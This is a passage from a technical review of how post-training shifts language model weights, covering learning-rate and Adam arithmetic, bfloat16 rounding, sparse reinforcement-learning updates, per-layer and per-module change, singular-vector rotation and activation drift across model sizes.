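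### Several recipes under one family name

Developers often vary the training recipe with model size, so comparing sizes within a family doesn't necessarily isolate the effect of size. For Llama 2, Meta sampled answers from the 70B chat model, kept those that scored best, and fine-tuned the smaller chat models on them. Learning these answers may change a 7B model more than it changes the 70B model, which is already close to producing them. The smaller models could therefore change more even if size had no effect of its own.

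Alibaba post-trained the largest Qwen3 models in several stages, including reinforcement learning, and the smaller ones mainly by distillation from the largest. A comparison between Qwen3 sizes is therefore partly a comparison between reinforcement learning and distillation.

In other families, the training recipe differs between small and large models before post-training starts. Google distilled the smaller Gemma 2 base models from a larger model, and *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes the base model of Llama 3.2 3B as a pruned and distilled version of a larger Llama. (Pruning removes parts of a trained network to make a smaller one.) This distillation happens before the base checkpoint exists, so it isn't part of the weight delta, but it makes the small and large base models differ in more than size.

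Chen and colleagues report a score of 0.208 for Qwen3 4B and its instruct version, far below the 0.823 for Qwen2.5 7B. The low score may come from comparing two chat models rather than from Qwen3's new recipe. Alibaba normally uses the plain name Qwen3-4B for a post-trained model and adds "Base" to the name of the pretrained one.

Developers may also change the learning rate with model size, and the learning rate directly affects ε. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) lowers the rate in inverse proportion to the model's width and describes this as a folklore practice.

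### How the learning rate and the number of steps set ε

Almost all language model developers train with Adam or a close variant. At each step, Adam moves a weight by the learning rate times the ratio of the weight's recent average gradient to the gradient's recent typical magnitude. Multiplying every gradient by ten scales both parts of the ratio equally, so the step stays the same. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about the learning rate at every step.

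Let η be the learning rate, T the number of steps and w the typical (root-mean-square) size of a weight. There are two limiting cases:

- if all of a weight's steps have the same sign, ε ≈ ηT / w
- if their signs are random, ε ≈ η√T / w

With a learning rate of 0.00001, 1,000 steps and weights of typical size 0.02, each weight moves by 0.01 if all its steps have the same sign, and ε is 0.5. If the signs are random, most of the movement cancels, the typical weight moves by 0.00032, and ε is 0.016. Real training falls somewhere between, depending on how consistently the data push each weight in one direction.

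These formulas assume a constant learning rate, no weight decay (a gradual shrinking of all weights) and no clipping of large gradients. Many developers reduce the rate to zero along a cosine curve, which halves the result when all steps point in the same direction and lowers it by about 40 per cent when their directions are random. Individual steps can also be larger than η. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) uses η as the effective bound on a step and 10η as a conservative one.

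Running the calculation backwards helps interpret the measured values. The table assumes a rate of 0.00001 and a typical weight of 0.02 for every pair, although the real values surely differ.

| Pair | ε | Steps needed if all agree | Steps needed if signs are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.006 | 12 | about 140 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 90 | about 8,100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.156 | 312 | about 97,000 |
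| Gemma 1 2B | 0.610 | 1,220 | about 1.5 million |

Any of the first three values could come from an ordinary post-training run. The value for Gemma 1 would require updates that mostly point in the same direction, a higher learning rate, or a different starting checkpoint.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) provides some direct evidence for the role of the learning rate. It measured the distance between pretrained and fine-tuned weights in OLMo-30M, a 30-million-parameter model. The distance was approximately proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on how long pretraining had lasted. The model is tiny by current standards, but the argument about Adam's steps doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

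Size can still affect ε through w. In a matrix with n columns, each output is a sum of n terms, so the entries have to shrink roughly as 1/√n for the outputs to stay the same size. With a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of steps, ε then grows as √n, so doubling the width multiplies it by about 1.4. Under the earlier argument from the smallest sufficient change, ε would instead fall as 1/√n.

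Looking at the model's outputs reconciles the two. If the updates line up with the inputs, as gradient updates tend to do, each of the n entries adds about η to the change in an output. The change therefore grows as ηn, while the original output stays about the same size, so a fixed learning rate would alter a wide model's outputs more than a narrow one's. Lowering η in proportion to 1/n, which is the folklore practice, prevents this. It also makes ε proportional to (1/n) · √n = 1/√n, as in the argument from the smallest sufficient change.

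If a developer lowers the learning rate for larger models, those models will have smaller relative changes, and the immediate cause will be the learning rate. If the developer uses the same rate at every size, the larger models may not have smaller relative changes. Someone who has only the released checkpoints can't tell whether a small ε means that the model needed little change or that the developer used a low learning rate.

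### What rounding to bfloat16 does to small changes

The formulas treat weights as exact numbers, but bfloat16 can only store values at coarse intervals. Near 0.02, these values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 is rounded away. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* gives about 1/256 of the weight as a rule of thumb for the smallest visible change.

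A single step at a learning rate of 0.00001 is too small to pass this threshold for most weights. Training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights at 32-bit precision, so that small updates add up instead of being lost. The bfloat16 weight changes only when the total gets large enough. *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) calls this "weight sticking" and finds that it slows down reinforcement learning, where learning rates are typically low.

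At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 0.02 needs 62 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports a similar delay for Qwen3-1.7B at about that rate. Only 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of the bfloat16 weights change per step, and the copy of the model that generates answers for training lags 50 to 150 steps behind the 32-bit weights.

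Rounding to bfloat16 can leave most weights unchanged and still have little effect on ε. Suppose training starts from the bfloat16 base checkpoint and takes 1,000 steps of 0.000001 with random signs. The 32-bit weights move by about 0.00003, which gives an ε of 0.0016. After rounding, about 95 per cent of weights near 0.02 are back at their starting values, but each of the others has moved by 0.00012, so ε is still about 0.0014. After only 100 steps, practically no weight has moved far enough to round to a new value, and the measured ε is zero.

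Nazemi and colleagues and *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* both propose stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the result is correct on average. In the 1,000-step example, this would change about a fifth of the weights and raise ε to about 0.003. The rounding method can therefore double the measured drift even when the optimizer computes the same updates. This probably doesn't matter for Llama 3.2 1B, whose ε is above 0.1, but it could matter for models that change very little.

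### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The type of post-training clearly affects how many weights change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compares checkpoints from before and after each stage and finds that supervised fine-tuning leaves only 6 to 15 per cent of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning leaves most of them unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained base, 86 per cent of the weights stayed the same after more than 8,000 steps. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a test designed for bfloat16 and finds a similar difference, with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent unchanged after supervised fine-tuning and 36 to 92 per cent after reinforcement learning.

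Papers disagree about why reinforcement learning produces sparse updates. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* suggests that sparsity is intrinsic to reinforcement learning, since developers used no penalty or constraint to encourage it. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* attributes it mainly to the learning rate. In its experiments, reinforcement learning became unstable above a rate of about 0.000005, and at usable rates most individual updates are lost to rounding. Raising the rate makes more weights change. The learning-rate explanation is more convincing because the experiments varied the rate directly, and it also fits the arithmetic for Adam. In practice, the effects of reinforcement learning and a low learning rate are hard to separate, since stable reinforcement learning requires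 low rates.

Either way, the results cast doubt on one of Wang's explanations. Wang attributes the large changes in Llama 3.2 to heavier reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the small change in Mistral 7B v0.3 to a recipe of mostly supervised fine-tuning. If reinforcement learning usually makes small, sparse updates, Llama 3.2 should have changed less than Mistral. Long supervised training or high learning rates more likely caused the large changes in Llama 3.2, although this can't be confirmed from the checkpoints.

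Chen and colleagues held more of the setup fixed by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data with three methods. Direct preference optimization kept the leading directions close to the base model's in every kind of matrix. Proximal policy optimization (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) and reward-ranked fine-tuning (supervised training on the highest-scoring answers) both rotated some matrices noticeably further. So at a fixed size, the objective alone can affect how the weights move.

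### Experiments that fix part of the recipe

*TopoTuner* (Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues, 2026) fully fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for six epochs (passes through the data) on each of four tasks. These runs can be used to see how much the data and the base model matter at a fixed size. The learning rate was 0.00002 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.000005 for Mistral 7B v0.3. For Qwen3 8B it was 0.00002 on GSM8K and 0.00001 on the other tasks. The step counts below follow from the dataset and batch sizes, and the last three columns give the mean relative change per weight.

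| Task | Steps | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | about 2,800 | 26.1% | 25.6% | 12.6% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of short texts) | about 1,900 | 11.1% | 12.6% | 8.8% |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | about 4,700 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 6.7% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | about 3,800 | 21.7% | 21.2% | 7.2% |

These percentages aren't comparable with ε. Erol and colleagues divide the change in each weight by its original size and average the results, so a weight that started near zero can contribute a huge percentage. Most weights barely changed. On GSM8K, only 28 per cent of Llama's weights and 15 per cent of Qwen3's changed by more than a millionth. Erol and colleagues trained in bfloat16, so rounding may explain much of this.

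On GSM8K, Llama changed twice as much as Qwen3, with the same learning rate and data and almost the same number of parameters. Mistral's learning rate was a quarter of Llama's, but it changed about as much. Smaller typical weights in Mistral's base model would explain this, because w is in the denominator of both formulas, but Erol and colleagues don't report typical weight sizes. The relative change therefore depends on the base model as well as the recipe.

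The training data also matter, not just the number of steps. At the same learning rate, Llama changed more in 2,800 steps on GSM8K than in 4,700 steps on IMDB. GSM8K's answers are worked solutions, while IMDB's are one-word sentiment labels, so GSM8K may push the weights more consistently in one direction. The batch sizes also differed, which could explain some of the difference.

Chen and colleagues instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on different amounts of Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instruction–answer pairs. The alignment score fell from 0.976 with 10 per cent of the data to 0.935 with 25 per cent, 0.903 with 50 per cent and 0.889 with all of it. Meta's own chat model scores 0.814. The model is the same throughout, so its size can't explain the differences.

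Converted to angles, the scores rise from about 13 degrees with a tenth of the data to 27 degrees with all of it, a factor of 2.2. If the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, random steps would give a factor of about 3.2. The score reflects only the most rotated directions, so it may not follow ε closely, but these results suggest that drift grows more slowly than the amount of data.

### How much room this leaves for size

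Nearly all of this is compatible with the view that larger models change less. The comparisons between generations show that a new recipe can raise or lower ε at a given size. They don't show how ε changes with size under any one recipe, so they don't contradict the pattern within Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2.

Reinforcement learning also provides some support. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* reports that larger models within a family tend to have more unchanged weights, although it notes that the exact training configurations aren't always available. A fixed learning rate would probably not produce this pattern. If the weights shrink with width, the rounding threshold shrinks too, so more weights should change in a larger model. The pattern suggests that developers trained the larger models with lower learning rates or for fewer steps, or that the updates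 in larger models were less consistent with each other.

The best argument that size matters is that it may influence which recipe developers choose. If larger models need lower learning rates to train stably, or reach the desired behaviour in fewer steps, then size affects drift through the recipe. Whether this counts as an effect of size or of the recipe may not matter for predicting the drift of a typical 70B chat model. But it matters to someone who fine-tunes a 70B model at a learning rate suited to a 7B model, because size alone wouldn't keep the weight change small.

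*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes narrow fine-tuning of two 120B models that changed the weights by only about 0.003 per cent. Extending the size trend from Llama 3.1 8B to 120B would give an ε of about 0.015, or 1.5 per cent, which is some 500 times as much. The small change evidently reflects the narrow training rather than the models' size, so such models should not be included in a chart of size against drift.

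No published study seems to measure weights across model sizes while keeping the rest of the training recipe fixed, although such experiments exist for activations. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* comes close, since it trains models of several sizes on the same data with learning rates scaled to width. However, it measures the benefit of mixing in pretraining data, which is relatively consistent across sizes.

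A proper test would be to train three or more base models from one family on the same data in the same order, once with a single learning rate for all sizes and once with a rate inversely proportional to width. If the argument from Adam is right, then with a fixed number of steps ε should stay level or rise with size at the single rate and fall at the scaled rate. Testing whether larger models need less change would also require stopping each run at the same improvement in loss. If ε then fell with size even at the single learning rate, size would have an effect that the choice of learning rate could not explain.

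## Which layers and modules hold the weight change

A single ε for a whole model doesn't show where the weights changed. Post-training could change every layer by about the same fraction, or mostly change the middle layers or those next to the input and output. Each pattern has a candidate among the pairs Wang measured. The developers didn't simply freeze part of the network in any of these pairs. All 291 tensors of Llama 3.1 8B differ between the base and chat models. In Qwen2.5 7B, only two of 339 tensors are identical, and both are small bias vectors (constants that a layer adds to a result).

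### Profiles over depth

Wang computes ε for each layer, numbering the layers from 0, and describes Mistral and Qwen2.5 as uniform. Their curves look flat on a chart that also includes Llama 3.2, partly because all their values are close to zero. The last column below gives each model's largest layer ε divided by its smallest.

| Pair | Layers | Lowest ε | Highest ε | Highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
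| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2 |

Of the eight models, Mistral has the least even weight change across layers, relative to its average. The ratios for the two larger Qwen models are nearly useless because the rounded values 0.01 and 0.02 could represent a true ratio anywhere between 1 and 5. "Nearly even across depth" is safest as a description of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 0.5B.

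The evidence for concentration at the two ends comes from Llama 3.2 1B, where layers 0 and 15 have the highest ε. The effect looks small, however. The mean over layers is 0.156, so if both end layers are at 0.17, the other fourteen average 0.154, only about a tenth less. The appendix mean of 0.122 would allow a larger gap, of up to 40 per cent, but another of Wang's figures is evidence against that. The most-changed tensor in a layer has an ε of 0.182 on average and 0.192 at most, so by this measure no layer is more than about 5 per cent above the average.

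The evidence that the weight change is largest in the middle layers comes from Gemma 2 2B. In a chart in Wang's appendix, ε is between 0.057 and 0.064 in layers 5 to 14 and falls to 0.022 in the late layers. These values don't match the range of 0.04 to 0.08 in the main results. The profile may also be a long plateau followed by a drop, rather than a peak in the middle. Sixteen of the 26 layers exceed 0.05, and if the other ten are the last ten, then all the early layers exceed 0.05 too. A profile of that shape averages about 0.049, which is the published mean.

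A more serious problem is that the cosines for the same model contradict this pattern. The cosine distance, 1 − cos, rises almost steadily with depth, from an average of 0.00071 in layers 0 to 11 to 0.00113 in layers 12 to 25. For any single tensor, ε is at least √(1 − cos²), because no rescaling of the chat tensor can bring it closer to the base than that. Since no tensor in layers 12 to 25 has a cosine below 0.99741, a layer with an average cosine distance of 0.00113 must have a mean ε of at least 0.03. The last layers should be at or above that average distance, so an ε of 0.022 is too low for them. Perhaps the chart pools all the entries of a layer instead of averaging over tensors, which would let tensors with large entries dominate. Gemma 2 2B changed most in the middle by ε and most near the output by cosine distance, and it is the only pair of the eight with a reported peak in the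 middle.

Wang found practically no relation between a layer's gradient, relative to the size of its weights, and how far the layer moved, measured by cosine distance (a correlation of −0.12). Wang computed the gradients on the Gemma base model with twelve short, generic texts, so gradients on Google's own training data might look different. But the result is unsurprising if Google trained with Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient.

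Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape …*, fine-tuned twelve base models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same ten datasets, using 1,000 examples from each in the main runs. These controlled runs showed a fourth pattern, in which the weight change grew towards the upper layers. They plot the raw magnitude of the change, apparently without dividing by the size of the weights. Wang notes that the norm of the weights also tends to grow with depth in Gemma 2 2B, so the raw change could rise towards the output even if ε stayed even or fell.

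Harada and colleagues also correlated the change in each layer with the gain in benchmark accuracy. The correlation peaked about 60 per cent of the way through the network, where the patterns of weight change were also most similar across models. So the layers that changed most were not the ones whose change best predicted improvement. This result supports the occasional claim that fine-tuning mainly affects the middle layers only if the claim is about how useful the changes are, not how large.

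Activations are a poor guide to which layers' weights changed. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) finds that instruction prompts produce different activations mainly in the late layers of Gemma 2 9B, and raises the possibility that Google trained only those layers. But in the 2B model, at least, the weights of the early layers changed too.

### Sizes of one family at the same relative depth

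Layer 15 is the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B but sits halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, so layers have to be compared by relative depth. The first and last layers of the 1B model each make up a sixteenth of its depth, which corresponds to about two layers in the 3B and 8B models. Wang doesn't identify the layers that changed most in those two models, but they changed only about 1.2 times as much as the layers that changed least. The pattern at the ends is therefore weaker in the larger Llama models, if it exists there at all.

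Wang describes the Qwen2.5 curves as uniform at every size and doesn't say where they peak. The data include only one size each of Gemma 2 and Mistral. No one has shown that a pattern over depth holds across model sizes or families. ε also varies much less between layers than between models. Within a pair, the highest layer's ε is at most about three times the lowest's, even if the doubtful Gemma chart is included, while the mean ε of Llama 3.2 1B is 26 times that of Mistral 7B v0.3.

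### MLP and attention matrices

The weight change varies about as much between matrices within a layer as it does between layers, and in some models more. In Mistral 7B v0.3 and Llama 3.2 1B, the most-changed tensor in a layer has on average 1.5 times the layer's mean ε, and in Qwen2.5 3B it has twice the mean.

Sun and colleagues compare the matrices directly in Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B. In all three, the MLP weights changed more than the attention weights. This larger change in the MLP weights is the best candidate for a pattern that holds across sizes. In the 3B model, the change was especially large in the gate projection, which controls how strongly each MLP neuron responds. However, it is not clear what the charts measure. Sun and colleagues call it "relative changes" in the caption for the 3B model and "average parameter changes" in the text, and they give no formula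 for either.

If the values are unnormalised Frobenius norms of the delta, the result could be an artefact of matrix size. In Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP matrix has 3.5 times as many entries as the query matrix and 14 times as many as the key or value matrix, so equal changes to every weight would make its norm 1.9 and 3.7 times as large, respectively. If the values are average changes per weight, they are adjusted for the number of entries but not for the typical size of the weights. If MLP weights were twice as large as attention weights and changed by twice as much, both would have the same ε. The result carries over directly to ε only if the changes are measured relative to the base weights.

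The prominence of the gate projection is harder to dismiss as an effect of matrix size. The gate and up projections in a layer have the same shape, so the number of entries can't explain a difference between them.

Wang's control experiments allow a partial check with normalised values. They include a symmetric version of ε for the attention tensors of one middle layer, which is 0.0050 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.0207 in Llama 3.1 8B. If "symmetric" means that the denominator is the sum of both models' norms, ε itself is about twice as large, at 0.010 and 0.041, compared with whole-model averages of 0.015 and 0.045. On that reading, the attention tensors changed somewhat less than average, which agrees with Sun and colleagues. However, the difference in Llama is under 10 per cent, and the check covers only one layer per model.

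Training for a different purpose may reverse the order. In the study of reasoning models mentioned earlier, the attention output projection had the largest absolute shift, even though it has fewer entries than an MLP matrix.

### Singular values and singular vectors

The norm of a delta measures only its size. To see how the delta changes a matrix, researchers use the singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of simple terms. Each term takes the input's component along one direction (the right singular vector, v), multiplies it by a factor (the singular value, s) and places the result along an output direction (the left singular vector, u). Post-training can change the factors or rotate the directions.

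Instruction tuning mostly rotates the singular vectors of a weight matrix. Chen and colleagues compare the query matrix in layer 14 of Qwen2.5 7B with the same matrix in the chat model. The 256 largest singular values are nearly the same in both, but their singular vectors rotate, and those with smaller singular values rotate more.

This is less remarkable than it may seem, because a small random delta would do much the same. For a delta D, the standard approximations are:

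- change in the i-th singular value ≈ uᵢᵀDvᵢ
- rotation between neighbouring directions i and j, in radians ≈ the typical size of uᵢᵀDvⱼ, divided by the gap sᵢ − sⱼ

In an n × n matrix with a random delta, the first quantity is about ε/√n of a typical singular value. For Qwen2.5 7B, which has a width n of 3,584 and an average ε of 0.015, that is 0.025 per cent. The matrix's 3,584 singular values lie in a limited range, so neighbours are only about 2/n of a typical value apart. Dividing the first quantity by this gap gives ε√n/2, or about 0.45 radians (26 degrees). The largest singular values are further apart, so their directions rotate less, as in the measurements.

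The same reasoning applies to the comparison of training methods in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chen and colleagues find that the leading directions of the key and value matrices stayed almost fixed under all three methods. Proximal policy optimization mainly rotated the query matrix, and reward-ranked fine-tuning mainly rotated the MLP matrices. The key and value matrices have only 512 outputs each, compared with 3,584 for the query matrix. They therefore have fewer singular values, with wider gaps between them, and would rotate less even if their ε were the same. Comparing methods on the same kind of matrix avoids this problem, and the differences there show that the training method influences which matrices rotate.

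For each kind of weight matrix, Chen and colleagues also compute the Frobenius norm in every layer and correlate the base model's norms with the chat model's. The average correlation is 0.998 for Qwen2.5 7B and 14B and 0.997 for Llama 3.1 8B, so post-training hardly altered how the size of the weights varies with depth. However, the correlation would be the same if post-training had also rescaled all layers by the same factor.

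*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) examines the scaling of individual singular values in the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and in a reasoning model distilled from the same base. As a control, it includes a comparison with another base model, in which the scaling factors follow no regular pattern. Without this comparison, it would be hard to know whether a regular pattern in a chat model came from post-training.

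### Why low-rank copies of the delta save no space

A delta that needed only a few of these terms would take little space to store. A rank-r approximation of an n × m matrix keeps r terms, which takes r(n + m) numbers instead of nm. For a square matrix, this saves space only when r is less than half the width.

For Qwen2.5, Wang looked for the smallest rank r that reproduces the delta with an error of at most 5 per cent of its Frobenius norm, which is one definition of *effective rank*. The error is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values left out, so the omitted terms can hold at most 0.25 per cent of the squared norm. The average ratios of low-rank to original storage are all above 1. They are easier to interpret alongside two values calculated from the shapes of Qwen2.5's matrices, the ratio for a delta of pure random noise at the same 5 per cent tolerance and the ratio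 at full rank.

| Model | Average ratio | Range over layers | Random noise | Full rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.219 | 1.194–1.223 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.180 | 0.800–1.206 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.198 | 1.112–1.209 | 1.24 | 1.28 |

By this test, the delta of the 0.5B model is almost as hard to compress as noise. The deltas of the two larger models have slightly more structure, but the 3B model's has more than the 7B model's, so there is no steady trend with size. Only one of the 88 layers, in the 3B model, takes less space in low-rank form.

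Rounding raises the measured ranks. Storing the chat weights in bfloat16 adds an error of about 0.15 per cent of their norm, spread over all directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, where ε is 0.015, that error is a tenth of the delta, twice what the test allows. After rounding, even a rank-16 update would therefore measure at roughly half of the full rank. The measured ranks are over 90 per cent of the full rank, so the updates must have been broad before rounding as well.

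A tolerance of 5 per cent is strict, and Wang points out that much of the spectrum may not affect the model's loss. That explains how low-rank adapters can work well although ordinary deltas have a high rank. Reducing the rank of an existing delta can still do harm, and Llama 2 7B Chat scored poorly on mathematics with a rank-128 delta.

### Embeddings, output matrix and normalisation weights

All the layer profiles leave out the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrix, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token. Together they hold about 13 per cent of the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen2.5 0.5B they are one shared matrix, which holds more than a quarter of the parameters. A mean ε over layers therefore covers a smaller share of the parameters in a small model than in a large one.

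When the embedding and output matrices are separate, they also receive different updates. A row of the embedding matrix gets a gradient only when its token appears in the training text, while every row of the output matrix gets a gradient at every position the model trains on, because the model assigns some probability to every token. Large changes are most likely in the embeddings of the tokens that mark the start and end of a user's turn, which may never have appeared in pretraining, but none of the studies here reports those changes separately.

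*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports weight changes by module for several post-trained variants of Qwen3-14B. About 98 per cent of parameters changed in every variant. Embeddings and layers account for most of the change, while normalisation weights changed much less, at about 55 per cent. Reinforcement learning changed the weights about as much as supervised fine-tuning did, whereas the studies described earlier found sparse updates. A higher learning rate or a different storage format might explain the difference.

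The paper also argues that reinforcement learning works mainly by reshaping the output matrix. Its evidence is that the maximum shift in that matrix is slightly larger after reinforcement learning than after one of the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. This is weak evidence because a maximum can depend on a single weight.

The result for normalisation weights is expected with Adam and bfloat16, because these weights are usually much larger than matrix entries. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a matrix entry of 0.02 needs about 6 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes, while a normalisation weight of 1 needs 200 to 400. The same absolute change is also a fiftieth as large relative to the normalisation weight as it is relative to the matrix entry.

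If normalisation vectors barely change, they lower Wang's unweighted means. A Llama layer has seven matrices and two normalisation vectors, so the ε of the matrices alone would be 9/7 (1.29) times the published mean. A Gemma 2 layer has four normalisation vectors, so the factor would be 11/7 (1.57). The published mean would understate the change in Gemma's matrices by almost a fifth relative to Llama's.

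## How the residual stream changes with depth and model size

In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, post-training changed the weights of every layer by nearly the same fraction. The difference between the base and chat models' residual streams can still grow with depth, because each layer's input already includes the changes from earlier layers.

### How differences build up

Take one token position and one layer. Let x be the base model's residual stream before the layer, y the chat model's, and d = y − x. Write F for what the base layer adds to the stream it reads, and G for what the chat layer adds. After the layer, the difference is

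new d = d + [F(y) − F(x)] + [G(y) − F(y)].

The d on the right is the inherited difference, which passes through unchanged. F(y) − F(x) is the change in the base layer's output caused by the altered input, and it can enlarge the inherited difference or partly cancel it. Only G(y) − F(y) depends on how much this layer's own weights changed.

Suppose for now that F(y) − F(x) is zero and that each layer's own difference has a length of 1. In a model with 32 layers, these differences add up to a length of 32 if they all point the same way, but only √32, or about 5.7, if their directions are unrelated.

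The stream also grows with depth, so the relative residual difference depends partly on how the layers' ordinary contributions add up. Suppose each layer of the base model adds a vector of length 10 to a stream that starts at zero.

| Ordinary contributions | Differences | Relative difference after layer 1 | After layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unrelated | Aligned | 0.10 | 0.57 |
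| Aligned | Unrelated | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| Aligned | Aligned | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The same change in every layer can therefore produce a level profile, a steep rise or a steep fall. A rise is the most likely, because a real stream starts with a token embedding rather than at zero. If the embedding has a length of 30 and post-training doesn't change it, the relative difference rises from 0.03 to 0.09 even when everything is unrelated, because the shared embedding makes up a shrinking share of the stream.

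Each layer responds to the altered input it receives, and these responses compound. If every layer enlarges the difference it inherits by 5 per cent, the total after 32 layers is 75 instead of 32 in the aligned case, and 15 instead of 5.7 in the unrelated case. If every layer shrinks the difference by 5 per cent, the totals are 16 and 3.1.

Larger models in a family usually have more layers, so depth affects comparisons between sizes. If the differences are aligned and the ordinary contributions are unrelated, the relative difference would reach 0.89 after the 80 layers of Llama 2 70B, compared with 0.57 after 32 layers. A larger model could therefore have a smaller ε in every layer and still have as much drift at the output as a smaller one.

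### Slopes across a 53-fold range of sizes

The largest set of controlled measurements comes from Billa, who fine-tuned 15 models with roughly 0.1 to 6.9 billion parameters in 240 runs. Most of the models are transformers, but Billa also included a state-space model (Mamba) and a recurrent network (RWKV). All runs used sentences from Wikipedia, but the training objectives ranged from predicting the next token to contrastive objectives such as SimCSE, which trains a model to give two versions of a sentence similar vectors and different sentences dissimilar ones.

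Billa recorded activations before and after fine-tuning at seven relative depths, from 0.10 to 1.00, and averaged them over the tokens of each text. The study measures the change at each depth with the Procrustes distance, and uses 1 − CKA as a second measure. The slope of a straight line fitted to the seven values is positive if the change grows towards the output.

The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary training on the nine smaller models. Some of these runs trained the upper layers more by design, either by freezing the lower half of the network or by using lower learning rates nearer the input. But the slope was also positive when every layer had the same learning rate, so these choices didn't create the pattern.

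For OPT and Pythia, two families of decoder models, Billa repeated the measurement at larger sizes.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Slope, next-token prediction | Slope, SimCSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | full | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| OPT-1.3B | full | 0.219 | 0.216 |
| OPT-2.7B | LoRA | 0.179 | 0.247 |
| OPT-6.7B | LoRA | 0.197 | 0.262 |
| Pythia-160M | full | 0.131 | 0.418 |
| Pythia-1.4B | full | 0.174 | 0.323 |
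| Pythia-2.8B | LoRA | 0.150 | 0.361 |
| Pythia-6.9B | LoRA | 0.147 | 0.382 |

For next-token prediction, the slope stays between 0.179 and 0.219 in OPT while the number of parameters grows 53-fold, and between 0.131 and 0.174 in Pythia. Neither family shows a trend with size. Because the slope measures only how unevenly the change is spread over depth, these results don't show whether the amount of activation drift depends on model size.

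Fine-tuning on next-token prediction changed the two smallest models, OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, by the same Procrustes distance at the last depth, 0.278. OPT has the steeper slope because its earlier layers changed less. Averaged over the seven depths, Pythia changed about twice as much as OPT (0.140 versus 0.071), even though its slope is lower.

In Pythia-160M, replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA cuts the average change from 0.140 to 0.066, but a line fitted to Billa's LoRA values still has a slope of 0.13. Billa used LoRA for every model from 2.7B up so that they would fit in memory. The total change in those models could easily be half of what full fine-tuning would have caused, and the slopes would not show it.

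### What the last depth contributes

Most of the slope comes from the final measurement, at depth 1.00. Without it, the slope falls from 0.21 to 0.08 in OPT-125M, from 0.13 to 0.04 in Pythia-160M and from 0.51 to 0.09 in GPT-2 medium. By CKA, the change is even more concentrated at the last depth. In OPT-125M, it rounds to 0.000 at the first six depths and is 0.081 at the last.

Billa attributes this concentration to the architecture, but the way it was measured may also contribute. In some models, a few very large dimensions dominate CKA. The final normalisation, which comes after the last layer, can shrink these dimensions, and changes in the rest of the stream would then suddenly become visible. Billa doesn't state whether the last measurement was taken before or after this normalisation, though common software for these models returns the normalised version. BERT normalises its stream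 after every block, and its profile rises smoothly, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

The slope can be positive even when the output end didn't change most. When Billa trained Pythia-160M on SimCSE, the change was 0.13 at depth 0.10, about 1.17 from depth 0.40 to 0.75, and 0.57 at the output. The fitted slope is still 0.418, one of the steeper ones in the table above.

### Total change by size

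Billa's appendices list the change at every depth for the nine smaller models, but not for the OPT and Pythia models above 1 billion parameters, so BERT is the only family in which one can compare totals across sizes (110 million and 340 million parameters). The table averages the seven Procrustes distances for each objective under Billa's standard training.

| Objective | BERT-base (110M) | BERT-large (340M) |
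|---|---|---|
| Predicting masked tokens | 0.172 | 0.223 |
| Predicting masked spans | 0.157 | 0.217 |
| SimCSE | 0.327 | 0.344 |
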